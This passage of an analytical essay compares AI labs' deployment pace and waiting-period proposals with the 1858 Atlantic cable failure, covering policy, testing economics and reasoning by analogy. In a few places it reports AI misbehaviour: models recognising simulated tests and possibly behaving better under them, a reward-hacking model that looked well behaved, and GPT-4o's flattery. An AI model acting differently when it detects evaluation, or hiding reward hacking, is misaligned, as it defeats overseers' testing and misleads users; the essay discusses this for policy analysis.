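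Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a company knowingly doing less than it recommends. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public that month. However, Amodei proposed the longer wait as a law for every frontier company, and a company that waits alone falls behind the others.

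There is also good evidence of companies holding back. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security wasn't ready. It also delayed full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, and that the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of issues suggests the delay was useful, but it also shows how much work remained when the company was already close to training its next model.

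Access for outsiders has also improved. OpenAI promised in September to let outside groups assess models during training, but *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms. Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Both companies already restrict some of their strongest models to selected users. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at the two companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If so, deadlines have not yet forced the companies to release those models.

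### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that companies need to slow down without stopping. AI already helps write code and filter data for the next generation of models, and Amodei fears that models will soon build their successors without human understanding, each faster than the last. A waiting period like Amodei's would give people time to examine a new model before the company uses it to help develop the next one. The company could still use older models for research during the wait.

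Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) made similar estimates for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
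|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The total delay can be longer than one waiting period because several generations of models each have to wait, but it isn't much longer, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the figures are. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

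Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would not add that much time. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14 days much more harshly, comparing AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland would also prefer a pause, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China, but considers the waiting period a useful first step.

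A company could get around a waiting period by disputing when a model was finished. To prevent this, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the numbers that make up the model. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. Changing the model would change the hash, so nobody could swap in a different version without detection. The wait would start at ten days and could rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving large teams of agents or very long tasks, take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait.

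### Outside checks

Existing rules do less to guarantee testing time. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that could give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A company could offer much less time and still comply. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how officials used other powers that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models until July, so the government may be able to delay a release for longer than the order suggests.

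In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of these deadlines sets a minimum time for testing a model, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing them.

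An auditor could still make the boundary more visible, as Rasmussen wanted, by recording how long each test lasted and comparing that time with the original standard and the last release. This would depend on independence and good methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both among the groups now doing this work.

### The case against delay

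David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but that it "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. His point about cost is sound if the rules cover everyone, since a $5 million assessment would add half a per cent to the cost of a $1 billion model and double the cost of a $5 million one.

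The effects of a waiting period depend largely on which models the law covers. Amodei's would apply only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and annawang's version also exempts models below a minimum capability. Most custom business models would fall well below both thresholds. A challenger about to catch up with Anthropic would have to wait, so Sacks's worry about competition has some merit even under a narrow rule. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates see risks in small models, particularly ones that users can download and alter. Exempting small models would keep costs down but would not address those risks.

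If AI speeds up medical research, waiting also means that some people will die who would otherwise have lived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that democracies will lose their lead to authoritarian states. For these reasons he opposes a full pause, though he supports the shorter wait.

The harm a delay does depends on what it holds up. A 60-day wait before a model helps to build its successor need not stop hospitals or scientists from using that model, but the same wait before release would. *Expanding External Access* describes another possible drawback of longer outside testing. Developers may keep changing a model during the 20 business days before release, so the testers may spend a month examining a version that nobody will use.

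## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Comparing AI development with the 1858 cable is an argument by analogy. Such an argument uses the known likenesses between two things as evidence that they may be alike in another way. The economist John Maynard Keynes named its parts in 1921, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains his terms. The positive analogy is the set of known likenesses, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy covers facts about one thing that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out for the other.

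Like today's AI developers, the cable company worked under commercial pressure with a system whose limits nobody had fully measured. One difference is that engineers can copy an AI model, which they could not do with the cable. We don't yet know whether pushing AI systems past their tested limits will end as badly as it did for the cable.

### What a single case can show

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour live in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that lines of the same length do.

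Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, therefore required a causal link between the known similarities and the conclusion. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, more broadly requires a clear connection between the similarities and the outcome in the known case, and no critical difference in the new case that would break it. Which differences are critical depends on the lesson being drawn. For example, the depth of the Atlantic matters a great deal to a lesson about repairs but hardly at all to one about skipped tests.

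An analogy is strongest when the same equation describes both things, as with a cable and a heated bar, because results from one can then be applied to the other, as Thomson did. No such equation links a cable to an AI company, so the numbers from 1858 can't be applied to AI development.

One case also can't show how often something happens, and people remember this one because it failed. Few would write about an electrician who overdrove a cable without damaging it. The cable is therefore almost no evidence that AI developers will have a disaster, but it does more to support the weaker claim that somebody should check for the same mistakes. Benjamin Franklin used an analogy this way in 1749. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, then wrote "Let the experiment be made" to find out whether metal points would attract lightning too.

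### Earlier uses of the cable as a lesson

People soon drew lessons from the cable. According to Bright, James Stuart Wortley, a chairman of the company, compared the coils to a poker that bores a hole in a board but burns the board. Bright himself said that someone had raised high-pressure steam in a low-pressure boiler. This comparison goes too far, because a boiler has a rated pressure and nobody had rated the cable for voltage.

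*Don't Look Back in Anger*, Ryan's 2018 talk to Python programmers, used the story to teach technical teams about feedback and honest reflection. Its summary wrongly calls Whitehouse the lead engineer and jokes about a pipeline eaten by a whale, though the whale in Bright's history only grazed the cable. The lesson about honesty still holds, since Whitehouse did hide how he had received his messages.

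*Two cable samples, not obvious museum ‘heroes’, brownish* (Widdicombe, 2025) compares the telegraph with AI directly, but its subject is hype and raw materials. Victorians described the cables as nerves joining the world into one mind, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of "magic intelligence in the sky". Both technologies also depended on materials that few users thought about. None of these uses of the story includes the argument about pushing a system too hard.

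### The argument in five premises

That argument needs five premises:

1. Someone raised a stress on the system beyond what anyone had tested.
2. The stress caused the failure.
3. The motive was speed.
4. Warnings were available beforehand.
5. A gentler method would have been just as fast.

If all five are true, the operator could have avoided the failure without losing any time. If no gentler method was as fast, the operator had to choose between speed and safety, and taking some risk may have been reasonable.

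| Case | Beyond the tests? | Caused the failure? | For speed? | Warnings? | Gentler way, as fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 cable | Yes | In part | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Fast sampling in reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | Probably | Unknown | Yes, but vague | Unknown |
| Claude's token-selection bug, 2025 | Probably | Yes | Yes | Only after release | Probably not |
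| AISI's test, July 2026 | Yes | In part | No | In part | Unknown |

Only fast sampling clearly meets all five conditions. It fits the usual story of the cable better than the cable does.

**Going beyond the tests.** Nobody had set a voltage limit for Whitehouse to exceed, but the same project did set a limit for the pull on the cable. Bright records that while the cable was being laid, the engineers normally kept the pull to 1,700 pounds, less than a quarter of what they thought it could bear. Once, during an emergency splice, they let it rise above two tons for a few minutes because they would otherwise have lost the cable. They knew roughly how much of their margin they were using up, while Whitehouse had no such figure for voltage.

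Every AI release goes beyond its tests, because users will type things that no tester tried. The premise that a system was run past its tested limits is therefore true of every model and explains nothing by itself. It is useful only when someone can name the stress that increased, such as the number of agents in a team or the weight that training gives to users' approval.

The weakest premise in the cable comparison is that high voltage caused the failure. Lindley (2004), in *Degrees Kelvin*, writes that nobody could ever establish the exact cause, although he has no doubt that the high voltage made the cable fail sooner. He also reports a test, left out of *The Spectator*'s extract from Varley's report, in which two electricians put thousands of volts on a perfectly insulated length of cable in seawater without harming it. If this is right, high voltage could do serious damage only where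 the insulation was already bad.

An operator who doesn't know where the weak places are has to assume there are some, and Whitehouse already suspected one. This applies even if, as one could argue, the bad insulation was the real cause.

Researchers can train the same model twice and change one thing, which nobody could do with the Atlantic cable, so the evidence for AI can be much better. In the experiment with an exact sampler, researchers did this and found that the mismatch had ruined the run. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-4o.

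**The motive.** Whitehouse designed the coils for speed, but by mid-August 1858 he was struggling to get any signal through. The damage from haste came earlier, when Field insisted on a ten-month schedule. Money was also a factor. Hunt reports that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought doing the job properly would cost about £2 million. The promoters started with £350,000 because they judged they could raise no more.

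The distinction matters because more time would not have fixed every problem. Another year would have given the cable's engineers time to test samples, but not the money for a thicker core. Likewise, OpenAI mainly lacked a test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update, and nobody has shown that a deadline caused the problem, so a later deadline might not have helped.

People can always find warnings after a failure, but successful projects have plenty of them too, so it is fairer to ask whether a warning was specific and how much time and money it would have taken to check.

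The company could have cheaply found a flaw in the cable before the voyage by cutting up a few lengths. Field sold leftover lengths to the jeweller Tiffany, which cut them into four-inch souvenirs. Lindley writes that when Field examined some of the cut pieces the next summer, he found the copper well off centre, in places almost through the gutta-percha insulation.

Other measurements were falsely reassuring. On the first night of the final voyage, the signal vanished and then came back stronger than before. According to Lindley, the engineers persuaded themselves that cold and pressure had healed the gutta-percha. Bright also reports that the current from the *Niagara* moved the needle on the *Agamemnon* by 72 degrees at the start of the voyage and 68 at the landing, although the *Niagara*'s battery had weakened from a reading of 83 to 62½. Bright concluded that the insulation had improved.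 It may have, on average, but a thin spot leaks very little until it gives way.

The testers' warning about GPT-4o was vaguer, but testing for flattery would have taken little effort compared with withdrawing the update. In reinforcement learning, directly comparing the two programs gives a specific warning.

Thomson's galvanometer was gentler on the cable and made the coils unnecessary. A defender of Whitehouse could say that it was new and unproven, and that its first seagoing version reached the *Agamemnon* only just before the ship left for its trials in May. That defence is fair for the first few days of August, but not for 18 August, when the staff at Valentia went back to the coils after more than a week of reading messages on the galvanometer.

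A different route would also have helped. In 1860, promoters proposed a line through the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland, with a longest section of about 700 miles. By the law of squares, the retardation on that section would be

(700 / 2,000)² ≈ 0.12

of the retardation on a 2,000-mile cable with the same core. The line could therefore have carried signals about eight times as fast, though clerks would have had to pass on each message at every station. Investors worried about ice and did not pay for it.

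AI developers sometimes have an alternative as good as the galvanometer. Changing the number format, for example, stabilised reinforcement learning without slowing it. But Anthropic's exact method of choosing tokens presumably takes longer than the shortcut it replaced, and no known technique completes months of step-by-step testing in a week. In those cases safety requires giving up some speed, and the galvanometer example doesn't show how much to give up.

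### How a model differs from a cable

Voltage is a single quantity that an operator can turn down, but a model has many settings, and lowering one may not make it safer, as the coding tests at different levels of effort showed. This contrast comes partly from the usual account of the cable's failure, which blames one man's coils because that is easier. Heat, storage, splicing and storms also strained the cable.

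A dead cable was also easier to recognise than a faulty model, but only for people with a galvanometer. On 13 August the Newfoundland operators told reporters that the cable "remains all right". On 1 September half a million people filled the streets of New York to celebrate Field, as the last useful messages were getting through. The *Boston Courier* later asked whether the cable had been "a humbug", according to PBS.

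The operators could clearly see that the cable had failed when the spot of light they read signals from stopped moving. AI developers often lack such a clear sign. A flattering answer can look like a good one, and the flattering model scored better on OpenAI's own measurements. Some AI failures are as obvious as the cable's, such as a sudden jump in the loss during training, and developers deal with those much better.

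In 1858 nobody had the equipment to lift a broken cable from two miles down, but AI developers can usually return to an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and the K2-Horizon team did repeatedly during training.

Rolling back a model doesn't undo what it has already done. If the maintainer in AISI's test had accepted the malicious code, switching off the agent would not have removed that code from other people's computers. A developer also can't roll back copies of a model that are already on other people's machines.

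The cable's financial losses fell on shareholders who had chosen to take the risk. Their £1,000 shares fell to £300 after the failures of June 1858, rose above £900 when the cable landed, and were down to £500 or less in September. Field himself lost heavily. He had reserved 88 shares for American investors, but they bought only 27 and he had to keep the rest. Lindley puts the total loss at close to £2 million, but the company's capital was only £350,000.

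Early cables also harmed people outside these companies. The Red Sea cable never carried a complete message over its whole length, yet Bright says it cost Britain £36,000 a year until shortly before he wrote in 1903. Widdicombe writes that demand for gutta-percha destroyed forests in South-East Asia, because the trees' sap ran so slowly that collectors felled them whole, and that many of the workers worked in brutal conditions.

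An important difference, though one of degree, is how widely a fault can do harm. A faulty Atlantic cable could hurt few people beyond those who had paid for it or relied on its messages, while a faulty AI model can give bad advice to millions of users or attack someone who has never used it.

**Theory.** Thomson could calculate how signals would spread along a cable before it was built, but no comparable theory predicts how a model will respond to a new instruction. Many people did not accept Thomson's theory at the time, though. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, says transmission theory and cable design were still very much under debate when Field formed his company.

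Thomson's theory predicted signalling speed, but not the voltage at which a thin patch of gutta-percha would fail. Similarly, AI developers can estimate a good learning rate from small models, or how far to optimise against a reward model, but they have no formula for the behaviour that worries them most.

Tests can damage a cable, and Whitehouse's cutting and splicing may have done so. But a cable can't recognise a test and behave better because of it. An AI model may do something like this. In AISI's simulations, the newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that they were in a simulation.

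Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, only about 100 of them are evidence of how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. By the earlier rule of 3/n, those 100 rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent, whereas 1,000 unrecognised tests would have ruled out one above 0.3 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the developer learns nothing more by running additional tests of the same kind. No cable engineer had this problem, and it is the clearest case where the comparison makes AI look easier to test than it is.

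### How the cable industry recovered

The industry had begun to learn before the cable failed. After Thomson found that some copper conducted nearly twice as well as other copper, he pressed the board to set a standard for the new lengths it ordered in 1857. Hunt calls the result the first cable contract to specify electrical qualities. The manufacturer first said it had no time to test so much wire, then agreed to do so for £42 a mile instead of £40. The company paid 5 per cent more for copper that conducted 28 to 30 per cent better than average, but more than 2,000 miles of the older cable remained in use.

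After the cable failed, the Joint Committee held 22 sittings and ran experiments on copper, insulation, pressure, temperature and ways of finding faults. *Redeeming Failure* calls the committee's report the "bible" of British cable practice.

Engineers also needed common units. Whitehouse had offered to keep a master copy of his magneto-electrometer so that others could adjust theirs to match, but nobody accepted. With an agreed unit of resistance, a buyer could write a limit into a contract, a factory could test for it, and an electrician on shore could estimate the distance to a fault.

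The British Association, a national scientific society, formed a committee on electrical standards in 1861. The history website Not Even Past credits Thomson and a cable engineer with the initiative. Bright stresses a paper by his father and the engineer Latimer Clark.

Tests also became more like real use. For the Persian Gulf cable of 1863–64, engineers put the insulated core under the water pressure it would meet on the seabed. They also tested every joint, which, according to Bright, nobody had properly done before.

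The next Atlantic cable had a much heavier core. The table applies the earlier formulas to both designs and assumes copper of the same quality.

| | 1858 cable | 1865 and 1866 cables |
|---|---|---|
| Copper per nautical mile | 107 pounds | 300 pounds |
| Gutta-percha per nautical mile | 261 pounds | 400 pounds |
| Resistance per nautical mile | 12.8 ohms | 4.6 ohms |
| Capacitance per nautical mile | 0.137 microfarads | 0.168 microfarads |
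| Time to peak current at 2,000 nautical miles | 3.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |

The new core cut the retardation by more than half without raising the voltage. On that basis, the 2 to 2.4 words a minute that Valentia received in 1858 would become roughly 4.6 to 5.5. Copper 28 per cent better than the old wire would raise the rate further, to about 6 or 7. These are estimates, and the faults in the 1858 cable make the starting figure uncertain. Bright adds that in 1866 engineers connected condensers, which store charge, at the receiving end, and that this sometimes almost doubled the working speed.

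Better design did not bring immediate success. In 1865 the steamship *Great Eastern* began laying the whole cable alone. Twice, pieces of iron wire pierced the insulation, and the crew had to haul cable back on board to cut out the damage. While they were recovering a third fault, the cable broke and sank with 1,186 miles already laid. The crew hooked it several times in more than two miles of water, but their lifting gear kept breaking.

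The 1866 expedition carried stronger gear and tested the insulation continuously, so a fault could no longer go overboard unnoticed. It laid 1,852 nautical miles of cable in fourteen days, then went back, raised the lost cable and completed it. In 1858, no one could repair a fault at that depth.

The recovery had limits too. In *The Telegraphic Life*, Moyle (2015) searched company archives and found that cables needed an average of one repair voyage a year for every 500 nautical miles, a rate that did not improve between 1873 and 1914. A cable as long as the one laid in 1866 would therefore need between three and four voyages a year, though conditions varied widely between routes.

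The service seemed more reliable because companies improved their stations and laid duplicate cables so they could reroute messages. They also kept repair figures secret for commercial reasons. Moyle thinks that with less secrecy, engineers might have founded the study of reliability fifty years earlier. AI companies can repeat this mistake if they fix failures privately and publish only how well the service works.

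### When learning from failure is affordable

Field had already learned from a smaller failure. In 1855 he invited more than fifty guests to watch a steamer tow a sailing ship that was laying a cable between Newfoundland and Cape Breton. A gale blew up, and the crew had to cut the cable. He lost some cable and was embarrassed, but nothing stopped him from trying again. The following summer he used a properly equipped steamship and succeeded.

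The Atlantic cable was a much larger gamble. On the prospectus's forecast of a 40 per cent return, postponing it by a year for tests would have cost £140,000. A failure could cost the whole £350,000. Leaving aside later profits, the delay was worth it if testing cut the chance of failure by more than

140,000 / 350,000 = 40 percentage points

But a failed cable also earns nothing afterwards. If a working cable would have paid the same return for five years, a failure cost £1,050,000, and testing had to cut the risk of failure by only about 13 percentage points to justify the delay. Nearly three-quarters of the undersea mileage laid by 1861 had stopped working, so the risk was large enough to cut by that much. A lower forecast return would have strengthened the case for testing, because each year of delay would have cost less.

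The same calculation can lead a company to skip worthwhile tests when others bear most of the loss. Suppose extra tests cost an AI developer $10 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion failure by two percentage points. They prevent an expected loss of $20 million, so they are worth doing. But if only a tenth of the damage would fall on the developer, the tests save it just $2 million, and it has a financial reason to skip them. Insurance, liability or a legal duty to test could change that.

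People who expect AI failures to be correctable can point to a good record so far. OpenAI quickly withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o and was able to pause its long-running agent. Some faults appear only in use, as Microsoft found with long conversations, so developers who waited for a perfect test would never find them. Delay also postpones any good the systems could do.

The opposing view is that this record covers only failures that people could still correct. Anthropic's experiment with reward hacking produced a model that looked well behaved in ordinary tests. If developers used such a model to help build the next one, a fault could spread before anyone knew there was something to roll back. Häggström's comparison with driving through fog near a cliff applies to this kind of failure, because a driver who goes over the edge cannot correct the mistake.

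The cable's history can't settle this disagreement. After 1858 its promoters insisted that they could correct their errors. They were right, but they had money at stake and could not have known at the time that they were right. Even if they had been wrong, the result would have been another lost cable.

A developer can still judge, for each risk, whether learning by trial is reasonable. It is reasonable when the developer controls every copy, would notice a failure quickly and could repair the harm. The GPT-4o update met the first condition and came fairly close on the second, but nobody knows how many people acted on its bad advice, so it is unclear whether it met the third. A model that anyone can download fails the first condition from the day it is released, so its developer has to test it beforehand.
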